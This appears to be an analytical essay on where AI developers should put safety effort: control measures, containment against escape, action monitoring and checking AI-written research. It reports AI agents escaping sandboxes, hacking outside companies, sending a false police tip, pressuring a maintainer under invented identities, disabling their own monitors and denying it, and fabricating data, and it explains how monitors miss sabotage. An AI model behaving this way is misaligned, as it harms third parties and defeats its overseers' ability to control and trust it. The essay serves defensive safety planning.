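In May 2026 Greenblatt wrote rough notes on the technical safety work that most deserved a big, immediate push. One group of items amounted to putting control into practice. Greenblatt proposed that developers test their monitors and agents by attacking them, improve monitoring before and after actions take effect, prepare staff to respond to alarms, and build ways to detect rogue internal deployments after the fact.

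The 2025 ranking already allowed for catching rogue deployments as well as preventing them. Detecting them after the fact may suit a less willing developer because it need not delay anyone's work, but it does little against quick, irreversible harm.

Another group of items would prepare for handing work over to AIs. Greenblatt wanted better tests of whether a handover would go well, studies of AIs' biases, and public ratings to press companies to reduce slop. The notes also included making AIs better at conceptual work, which makes hard-to-check tasks more prominent than they were in 2025. Some readers objected that this would speed up AI progress in general. Greenblatt partly agreed, but expected the overall effect to be small. The remaining items included better examples of misaligned models for researchers to study, and methods for decoding reasoning that a model does not put into words.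 No item dealt specifically with escape, although better security for agents would make it harder.

A fuller ranking came with AI 2040, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the essay, also wrote what they call a very rough draft of an alignment roadmap for a less cooperative world, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a third party's summary, gives their order of threats, which differs from the 2025 order.

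| Threat | Place in 2025 | Place in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue internal deployment | First | No separate place, because it is a step towards the other threats |
| Hidden flaws planted in future models | Second, as part of sabotage | First |
| Sabotage of safety research | Second | Second |
| Manipulation and political influence | Fourth | Third |
| Escape | Third | Fourth |

The roadmap starts from what a misaligned AI would want. Whoever controls the most powerful future AIs will have the most influence over the long term, and each generation of AIs helps train and test the next. An AI that wants its goals to last should therefore try to plant them in its successors. It may also need to sabotage safety research to keep people from discovering that it is misaligned. A rogue internal deployment would help with both, since the AI could use it to experiment with hidden flaws and then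 install them.

So much of the difference comes from how the two documents divide up the threats. The 2025 list puts the security breach first, while the roadmap puts first what the AI would use the breach to do. Preventing rogue deployments is important under both, but the roadmap gives a stronger reason to examine training data closely, because an AI could plant a flaw through data it was allowed to produce, without any rogue deployment.

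The higher ranking of political influence is a clearer change of emphasis. In 2025 Greenblatt was not very worried about gradual manipulation that could slip past basic checks. Greenblatt and Larsen now point out that an AI with political control over its developer could persuade staff to turn off the safeguards, which would be as bad as a rogue deployment the size of the company. They rank political control third only because they guess it would be harder to achieve than planting flaws or sabotaging research.

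Escape ranks below all of these because an escaped AI would still need a great deal of computing power. It would have to work with another AI project, acquire hardware illicitly, or find a way to cause a catastrophe with very little computing power. This repeats the 2025 argument, and the roadmap's short lead time is consistent with ranking useful work above escape.

The roadmap also considers when an AI would act. If its copies share the same goals or can coordinate, they have more reason to wait for a good opportunity. Otherwise, some may risk attempts that could easily fail. The developer would then probably see more clumsy attempts and could learn from them. If it sees none, its AIs may be harmless, or they may be waiting for a better opportunity.

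Greenblatt and Larsen would usually start the pause once AIs are capable enough to automate AI research and safety work, because AI labour makes each month of the pause more productive. They accept some risk of losing control before then to save time for the handover. They also briefly discuss a more extreme option, in which a company stops using control early, hopes that its current AIs are not scheming, and uses what it saves to prepare the handover. This might make sense if the company was desperately short of time and thought scheming unlikely in its current models. This option goes much further than the 2025 advice for unwilling developers, because the company would give up protection against both kinds of threat.

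### Why the field began with concentrated threats

Control researchers studied concentrated threats first, partly for convenience. Shlegeris explained in early 2025 that they had mostly worked on preventing concentrated catastrophes because the problem was "simpler for various technical reasons", and that they hoped to do more on getting useful research out of scheming AIs. He was replying to John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), which argues that slop is a greater danger than scheming.

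The reply does not list the technical reasons, but the interview with 80,000 Hours suggests some. Acts such as hacking the data centre, which Shlegeris calls acute harm, are rare but highly incriminating. A monitor that uses little compute can pass the most suspicious actions to one that uses more, which passes a few of them to people. If the safety team sees even one real attempt, it can probably tell that the attempt was deliberate. The discovery is also evidence against every other copy, because copies of the same model are likely to be all scheming or all loyal. Sustained sabotage may never include an action that is so easy to interpret.

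Concentrated threats are also easier to test for. The roadmap describes control as relatively easy to evaluate, because researchers only need to estimate what an AI could do if it tried, not what it wants. To test for weight theft, they can ask an AI to play the attacker and count how often it succeeds. With research sabotage, they also have to decide how much worse the research became, which may be a matter of opinion.

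Work on diffuse threats has since grown. Terekhov and colleagues now describe diffuse AI control as a subfield of AI safety, and focus on tasks that are hard to grade or need intuition. Because work on concentrated threats started earlier, safeguards against them are better developed and likely to remove more risk per unit of effort. That is a good reason for developers to install those safeguards now, but a poor reason to keep new research on the same threats, since methods against diffuse sabotage may remove little risk for the effort mainly because few people have worked on them.

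## How much effort does security against escape deserve?

Before 2026, the case for containment rested mainly on thought experiments about what a hostile AI might do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and both companies later halted some of their work and cut models off from the internet. The incidents are a strong reason for a solid minimum of containment, because the models were only trying to finish a test. They are a much weaker reason to move effort away from research verification, because they reveal little about whether a scheming AI would rather escape or sabotage research.

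### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident took place at OpenAI in July. Several models were taking a test of their hacking ability, and one of them, an internal research model that the company never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models gained internet access on 8 July, which the test should have prevented, and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

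OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had already seen models reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise what the models had been doing. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The models also attacked OpenAI. By 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters, and Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. By Greenblatt's ranking, this is the more worrying part of the incident, because an AI with that kind of access is much closer to a rogue internal deployment than an AI loose on another company's servers is.

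OpenAI had a second, much smaller incident on 20 September, when a research model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the model sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France.

After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. One model extracted several hundred rows of a company's production data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Neither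 of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a batch of milder cases, some of them on US government websites. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that models submitted real forms against instructions, ran commands on a university's server and accessed paywalled data. In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide on 18 July, which the police system marked as spam. Anthropic didn't find the tip until 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

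The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of noticing the incident.

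These incidents differ in whether there was a working barrier for the models to cross.

| Incident | State of the barrier | Time until the organisation noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, July | In place, but the models got through | 8 days after they first got into Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's training run, September | In place, but with a gap | Under 12 minutes after the first reply |
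| Claude's four break-ins, from January | Missing by mistake | Up to about seven months |
| Claude's false police tip, July | None intended | 72 days |
| AISI's tests, July | None intended | Up to three days |

Only OpenAI's two incidents were escapes in the strict sense. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the test environment was supposed to be offline but was not, and Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if it had been. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to find out what they could do with it. A little initial effort on containment would have achieved a lot for these organisations, since much of the work was checking that a connection was closed or asking whether it needed to be open.

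The September incident shows another weakness, this time in stopping a model after an alert. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the model carried on for nearly two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. The delay did no damage, but two and a half hours could be enough time for something irreversible, such as the theft of the model's weights. A working automatic stop would have helped far more than faster detection.

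### What the developers bought

OpenAI first responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Meanwhile, it moved risky work into stronger isolation, removed services that many workloads had shared, and tightened access to model weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no dollar figure for these measures but refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

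The September incident led to a broader stop, even though it did less harm. In its safety case, a written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's decision to pause all training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and searched for others. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, and OpenAI abandoned the model involved. The two stops together lasted about 25 days of the roughly eleven weeks after the July break-in, though they covered different kinds of work.

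That is far short of the six-month pause that Greenblatt's 2025 ranking assumes a developer would be willing to make, but it shows that a leading company will interrupt its most valuable training for weeks after a failure that everyone can see. It is much less certain that the company would do so if it only suspected that an AI had been spoiling its research.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models in what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages that models can search and browse without touching a live site. It has also set aside computing power for teams of its own agents to attack the training environment continuously, and must complete such an exercise before each major training run. After July the company had cut most of the environment's outside connections but kept a few for purposes such as logging. Its agents found weaknesses in almost all of these, according to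 Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Agents also got out of the virtual machines meant to hold them and found ways to communicate that nobody had approved. But they found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the company's monitors detecting it, according to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

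Partial containment may therefore be worth much less than it seems. Suppose each outside connection has a 90% chance of containing a weakness that a model could exploit. A developer that cuts ten connections to two still has a 99% chance of having left a way out, so removing the last two reduces the risk more than removing the first eight. In this situation, a safeguard achieves little until it is nearly complete, which favours a blunt measure like going offline over patiently repairing each connection.

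Going offline also seems to sacrifice fairly little, at least during training. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI considers live internet access useful for teaching a model to browse. But the company does not consider it necessary for training or for most tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI plans to stay offline until its other safeguards justify wider access, but has not said how good those safeguards must be.

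Anthropic took similar measures. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and halted its riskier training environments for several weeks. It moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation and built a detector that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. In October it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable.

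Anthropic's largest security effort came before any of the disclosures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide drive that began in April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The drive sensibly protected model weights and customer data, but Anthropic concedes that it missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the break-ins happened. A large containment effort can thus leave an obvious gap if nobody has listed all the places where a capable model runs.

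AISI's remedies are more modest. It is adding finer controls on network access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and a requirement that staff justify internet access each time rather than grant it by default.

### Recklessness is weak evidence of scheming

The models in these incidents seem to have been trying to finish their tasks and little else. OpenAI's test contained 898 problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. When the agents got stuck, they kept going and looked for answers in places they were not supposed to access. Many continued for days after finding an answer that would have passed, because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it.

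Anthropic reached a similar view of Claude. It found that Claude was reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the systems it was attacking were real. It found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

Three pieces of evidence are more troubling because they are closer to what one would expect of a schemer. When someone challenged the malicious code in AISI's worst case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model in internal use left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's restrictions. But AISI thinks its agent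 deceived people to solve the exercise, and a model with no long-term plan could also have done the other two things.

Any account of a model's motives warrants caution. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, the company withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have relied on Claude's stated beliefs. Most of these accounts also come from developers, who have an interest in how the incidents look. OpenAI did let METR and Redwood Research examine its incident, though, and their analysis runs to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

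Still, a capable schemer probably wouldn't attack another company so conspicuously just to raise a test score. Incidents like these are no more likely if a model is scheming than if it is overeager, and perhaps less likely. So they should barely change anyone's estimate of how common scheming is, and changing that estimate would have little effect on the division of effort anyway.

The estimate of how well barriers hold should be lowered. If models can get out of a test environment in search of answers, a model trying to escape for its own ends could presumably do at least as well. That raises the risk from concentrated threats in particular, which justifies moving some effort towards containment. The shift should be modest, because the agents in the July incident also kept up a joint effort for days, an ability that would be as useful for sabotage as for escape.

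The incidents also show that containment, like research verification, is worth the effort even if no model ever schemes. Every organisation in the table would have benefited from tighter limits on what its models could reach, regardless of why the models acted as they did.

The break-ins occurred in tests that encouraged hacking and left out the usual safeguards, so they do not show how often such things happen in everyday use. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that its customers get. But the problem also occurs outside hacking tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff were using for long research tasks. The model took enough unwanted actions that the company withdrew it, then restored limited access after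 adding safeguards.

### Why break-ins dominate the count

The known incidents of 2026 are a badly skewed guide to which kind of threat is more common. Hugging Face noticed intruders on its servers, and AISI's security team noticed data leaving a machine, but no one is in a similar position to notice and report a subtly misleading experiment.

A break-in leaves traces that are easy to search for, even where the victims noticed nothing. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic went through about 481 million records of its models' work. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million records, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found no other case as severe. No comparable filter exists for spoiled research, because a reviewer has to understand an experiment to see what is wrong with it. Transformer observes that this undramatic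 threat tends to worry people inside the industry most, because it is so hard to catch.

An invented example shows how far off the count can be. Suppose a company confirms nine break-ins and one case of sabotaged research in a year. If it notices 90% of break-ins but only 5% of sabotage, the true numbers are about ten and twenty. If we use the counts as a rough guide to the relative size of the two risks in the earlier model, with its original yields, the whole budget of ten units goes to concentrated threats under the raw counts, but only 3.5 units do under the corrected ones. Nobody knows the real detection rates, and a count of minor incidents is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. But a developer that uses the raw count is also guessing at the rates, because it assumes they are equal.

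The public sees even less. Mother Jones relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or other safeguards, with most of the results unpublished and no known harm. The same article mentions six cases of concerning behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September, including some in which models covered up mistakes and made up data. Made-up data could badly mislead a safety team, intentionally or not, and no count of escapes would include it.

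The bias affects spending as well as opinion. Each break-in in 2026 produced a list of repairs, which the companies paid for at once. That was reasonable, since the repairs were overdue. It would be less reasonable to set the next year's budget the same way, putting more effort into containment after each new escape and none into preventing research sabotage because nobody has found any.

### What a sealed environment leaves unsolved

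Containment gets harder as an AI's work becomes more useful. A model in training can work with a stored copy of the web, but one that helps with research needs access to the company's own systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Clubic, pointed out that research teams would practically have to move into the data centres to cut the servers off completely. As a compromise, OpenAI lets its researchers direct experiments remotely but gives the models access only to an offline environment.

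That compromise does little about harm an agent can do with the access its job requires. In early October, two OpenAI agents doing ordinary programming inside the company weakened its monitoring. One turned off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its own monitor and then denied it. OpenAI says both had taken routine instructions as permission. A barrier around the data centre would not have stopped them, because they were supposed to be working inside it. Tighter permissions might have, but an agent can't do its job without some permissions it could misuse.

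OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company relies most on sealed environments and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on other controls. The plan also warns against depending on sealed environments alone, and what happened in July strongly supports that warning.

A sensible developer would therefore keep adding containment as long as it hardly interferes with useful work. In training and testing, a developer can add a lot before that happens. Taking models offline, checking that they are offline and making sure someone can stop a run in minutes are all worth doing before almost anything else, and much of this takes little effort. Containment interferes sooner with work inside the company. The best measures there are probably those that staff and agents would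 hardly notice, such as removing unused permissions and keeping agents away from model weights and from the systems that monitor the agents.

Security against escape does not make an AI's findings more reliable. However well a developer seals its data centre, the results have to come out, because they are the reason for running the AI. If the AI runs a safety test badly, on purpose or by accident, its report will be just as wrong as it would have been with the internet connected. Staff may even trust the report too much because they know the AI wrote it in a secure data centre.

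## How much effort does monitoring of individual actions deserve?

A developer should put enough effort into action-level monitoring to cover every capable agent it runs. After that, the main limit is usually the time people have to review alerts, so reducing false alarms helps more than monitoring more activity.

Monitoring works best against flagrant acts, such as an attempt to copy a model's weights, where one good alert could be enough. With research sabotage, a monitor could flag every small flaw, correctly rate each one as minor, and still miss the sabotage. A complete record of what agents did may therefore be more useful than any single alert.

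### What makes a monitor useful

Google DeepMind measures its monitoring by three quantities, according to Shah and Flynn. Coverage is the share of agent activity that it monitors, recall is the share of misaligned behaviour that the monitors catch, and the third is the time to respond. Roughly, the chance of stopping a single harmful act is

P = coverage × recall × chance that the response comes in time

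Suppose coverage is 95%, recall is 80%, and half of responses come in time. The chance of stopping the act is then 38%. Complete coverage would raise it only to 40%, but timely responses in 90% of cases would raise it to 68%. A developer should usually start by improving whichever of the three is lowest.

However, the formula assumes that a harmful act is equally likely to happen anywhere. If an AI can tell which activity nobody monitors, covering the last 5% could matter more than covering the other 95%.

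Against sustained sabotage, the lowest quantity is nearly always recall, because a monitor may see a thousand harmful acts and recognise none of them.

### How false alarms use up human review

Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a month, and ten of those tasks include a seriously harmful act. The monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless tasks, so staff receive about 10,000 alarms a month. If each takes ten minutes to check, the company would need about eleven people working on them full-time.

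Now suppose the company has only two reviewers, who can check 1,800 alarms a month between them. If they cannot tell which alarms are most serious, they will find fewer than two of the ten harmful acts on average. The table shows how much various changes would help.

| Change | Alarms a month | Share the reviewers can check | Harmful acts found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,009 | 18% | 1.6 |
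| Monitor only half the activity | 5,005 | 36% | 1.6 |
| Catch all ten harmful acts | 10,010 | 18% | 1.8 |
| Cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% | 1,009 | 100% | 9.0 |
| Add a second AI check that removes 95% of false alarms and 10% of real ones | 508 | 100% | 8.1 |

When reviewers already have more alarms than they can read, doubling the coverage doesn't help them find more harmful acts, because false alarms increase at the same rate as real ones. The second AI check loses a tenth of the real alarms, but with it reviewers still find five times as many harmful acts.

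OpenAI's monitoring has a similar design. The company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automated review before a person responds. The first layer uses classifiers that need little compute and detect patterns in a model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI accepts some false alarms from these classifiers to miss less, and also sends on a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. That sample gives a rough measure of recall, the share of harmful acts that the classifiers catch. If the sample contained three harmful acts, the classifiers would probably have missed about sixty in total.

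Even with this filtering, false alarms limit how people can respond to alerts. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that only alerts from the training of OpenAI's most advanced models can page someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work wait for office hours, and OpenAI has turned off such pages for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. An alert from a test on a Friday evening could therefore wait until Monday.

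People at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries of agent activity a week, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. Developers elsewhere also struggle to review their agents' work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 software developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents wrote.

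### What the monitors have found

In a million coding tasks, Google DeepMind's prototype monitor mostly flagged misread instructions or overeagerness. These findings helped the company build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, so that staff can respond at once to problems such as accidental data deletion. Some effort on monitoring is therefore worthwhile even if no model ever schemes.

But if most flagged events are honest mistakes, sabotage that looks like an honest mistake will be grouped with the majority. Reviewers who have read hundreds of harmless cases may also expect the next one to be harmless. Shah and Flynn do not say what share of bad acts the prototype caught, and nobody can calculate that share from a million tasks without knowing how many bad acts they contained.

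OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff would have had time to intervene even if stopping the agents had taken as long as it did in September.

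The replay is good evidence for extending monitoring coverage. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the internal hacking tests where the July incident began, as Diario TI notes. Even a perfect monitor elsewhere in the company would therefore have made no difference.

OpenAI's example is weaker evidence about recall, the share of bad acts its monitors catch, which the company has not published. OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it expanded the system, and a future model might behave quite differently. Monitoring that takes thirty minutes is also quick enough for an attack that lasts days, but far too slow for a theft of weights that takes five minutes.

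### Why coverage is easy to overestimate

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid review. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

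OpenAI itself put its coverage of internal coding traffic much higher, at around 99.9%, according to Help Net Security. The two sets of figures may be based on different traffic, but a developer that believed the higher figure would have had little reason to put more effort into coverage.

The reviewers examined the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses, though at the end of October it was still working on one. The review took little effort. CNA reports that each organisation sent one researcher for the three weeks, or about six weeks of one person's work, not counting the time of OpenAI's own staff. That seems a very good use of effort for a company whose plans depend on knowing what its monitors cover.

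Agents can also reduce monitoring coverage themselves. In early October, two of OpenAI's agents weakened its monitoring during routine coding work, as described above. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen several cases of agents starting software with no monitoring. OpenAI did not rate the two October incidents among its most severe, but it had no satisfying explanation for them. It is now testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

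If the agents were just overeager, their behaviour is a nuisance that tighter permissions should mostly fix. If they tend to avoid monitoring, alert counts will be most misleading for the models that most need watching. Preventing the agents from accessing the monitors helps in both cases, but it is a containment measure, so a developer that budgets separately for containment and monitoring may undervalue it.

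A broken monitor can be hard to notice because it raises no alarms, just like a working monitor watching a well-behaved agent. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one person who used AI agents to build and run a software platform. Supervision worked well for behaviour the person could see directly. The clearest failures were in less visible areas, such as backups, whether audits had run, and whether monitoring was complete. This is only one case, but it suggests that developers should regularly test whether their monitors still respond to examples of bad behaviour. OpenAI does this with recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

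### When review comes too late

Monitors can also work as designed and still have no effect on a decision. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied the hazard analysis that Mylius used, along with two other methods, to an imaginary but typical AI developer based on public documents.

According to the analysis, both Anthropic and OpenAI review their coding agents' work after a session ends, so staff may add the code to the company's main codebase before the monitor's score arrives. Until the score arrives, the code's reviewer relies mainly on the submitting developer's endorsement and the agent's own explanation. The explanation shapes what the reviewer expects, so even a careful reviewer may check whether the code does what the agent says rather than whether it is safe.

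Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring delay is about 30 minutes. A company could make important code wait that long, which would slow work somewhat but require no extra staff. Long tasks need a different solution, because an agent that works for days can do a lot before its session ends. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for Codex and for the training of its most advanced models.

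Carlucci and colleagues also describe how several safeguards can weaken together over months. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each choice may be sensible, but pressure to be productive, fatigue from alerts and growing trust in the agents all push towards less control. Monitoring can also become inadequate overnight if a new model is introduced while the monitors are still suited to the old one.

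Removing rules that have never caught anything is particularly risky for concentrated threats. A rule that detects weight theft should almost never produce a real alarm, so a company that judged it by its record would remove it just because nobody had tried to steal the weights yet.

The analysis identifies ways oversight can fail but cannot show how often they happen, and its account of gradual decline assumes that nobody is trying to evade the safeguards. A scheming AI would presumably make the decline worse. To find out how serious the problem is, Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers give auditors confidential figures on coverage, the time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. A developer would need much the same figures to decide which part of its monitoring to improve.

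### Finding sabotage in the records

Monitors that look for serious incidents will tend to miss sabotage made up of small flaws. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an AI judge to score records of agents' work, counting misbehaviour as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences. That standard is sensible for deciding when to interrupt someone, but an AI that spread its sabotage over hundreds of minor flaws could stay below it every time. A developer that discards minor flags may therefore lose its best evidence of such sabotage.

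Suppose a monitor flags a minor flaw in 1% of an honest agent's tasks and in 2% of a saboteur's. The developer can learn almost nothing from one flag, but after 1,000 tasks the honest agent would have about ten flags and the saboteur about twenty. A developer that investigated any agent with at least fifteen flags would catch the saboteur about nine times in ten and wrongly suspect an honest agent about one time in twelve. After 10,000 tasks, the developer would hardly ever confuse the two. Software can count the flags, so this method needs little human attention until there is an agent to investigate.

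It is hard to know what an honest agent's record looks like. If all of a developer's agents are copies of one model, they might all sabotage research at the same rate, and a flaw in 2% of tasks would seem normal. The developer could compare the model's safety research with its other work, but safety research may have more flaws because it is harder.

Comparing different models on the same work looks more promising. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking recorded conversations and having other models continue from the same point. OpenAI uses this to compare how models behave, but a developer could also use it to check whether one model's safety research was unusually poor. However, models may notice that the tool responses are simulated and act differently. The method would also fail if all the models compared had the same bias.

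Old records may be especially useful for comparison. Carlucci and colleagues warn that, as agents write more of a company's code, tests and documentation, the agents' consistent biases become part of what reviewers consider normal. Records from before that happened could show how much the reviewers' sense of normal had shifted.

Logs kept to investigate break-ins can also help to find some kinds of sabotage. Staff could use them to discover that an agent ran an experiment five times and reported only the best result. If staff stopped trusting an agent, they could also use the logs to find everything else it had worked on. But the logs could not show whether the experiment was worth running, because judging that takes someone who understands the research.

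Storing logs is probably cheap compared with paying people to read them, and a developer can search them again when it has better monitors. Anthropic found its break-ins this way, up to seven months after they happened. Many developers outside the leading companies don't keep these logs. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63% of respondents required approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

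### Where the next unit of effort should go

Monitoring will probably become more expensive as models improve. The Stack, writing about Google DeepMind's roadmap, reports that the cost of defence will rise with the models' abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had already shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems, in a remark quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

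Monitoring may also catch less for the same effort. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Diario TI reports that the company's advanced models have gained more control over what that reasoning reveals. OpenAI therefore avoids penalising a model in training for behaviour that a monitor flags, because the model might learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. This weakens Christiano's argument that a developer can let small mistakes happen and train them away, since training against mistakes that a monitor finds could make the monitor less reliable.

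In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz objects to fixing misbehaviour one problem at a time and says that a developer who keeps doing so is "sitting on a time bomb". This is a strong objection to relying on monitoring to make a scheming model safe, because each fix addresses only behaviour that somebody noticed. It is a much weaker objection to closing gaps in monitoring coverage, since an unmonitored agent is a risk whatever the model's intentions.

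Extending monitoring is still worthwhile wherever capable agents run without it, particularly in tests, newly started software and work by outside partners. Automated monitors can do most of this work, so it mainly requires computing power and engineers' time. Agents whose permissions would let them do irreversible harm should come first.

Where monitors already run, a developer should focus on sending people fewer and better alarms, and on stopping agents without waiting for a person. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automate its 30-minute rule for pausing work after a serious alert. A false alarm would then delay the agent instead of waking someone. This is practical only if false alarms are rare. In the earlier example, a company could probably tolerate 508 pauses a month among a million tasks, but 10,000 might lead frustrated staff to turn the safeguard off.

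Once there are enough reviewers to keep up with the alarms, hiring more would do little against research sabotage, because they would mostly read about honest mistakes. Hiring a researcher who can tell whether an experiment is sound would probably reduce that risk more.

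## How much effort does checking AI-written research deserve?

The best-known argument for checking AI-written research more closely is John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research*, and it applies even if no AI sabotages the research. Wentworth distinguishes early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people and can do useful research, from superintelligence, which comes later and is far more capable. He accepts estimates of 2% to 20% for the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but thinks most of the danger comes later. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone, or leave people permanently powerless, unless somebody first solves technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Developers hope early AI will solve these problems, so he thinks the main danger at the early stage is that they will believe it has when it hasn't.

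Wentworth thinks the typical route to disaster starts when a developer asks early AI how to align superintelligence and gets slop. The safety team cannot test the answer without building the superintelligence and has only worked on weaker systems, so it misses the mistake and the company goes ahead. In one of Wentworth's variants, the AI flatters the researchers by arguing that their favourite idea will work. In another, the researchers ask the AI to criticise its own proposal and get arguments that sound good but have fatal gaps. They may also examine the AI, correctly conclude that it is not scheming, and wrongly infer from this that its research is sound.

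Better checking would not help with every variant. In some, the company never asks its safety team for a solution, asks only for show, or implements a good solution badly. A reader objected that these are failures of leadership, which no technical research can fix. Wentworth replied that managers and regulators find it much easier to act sensibly in a well-understood field, such as electrical engineering.

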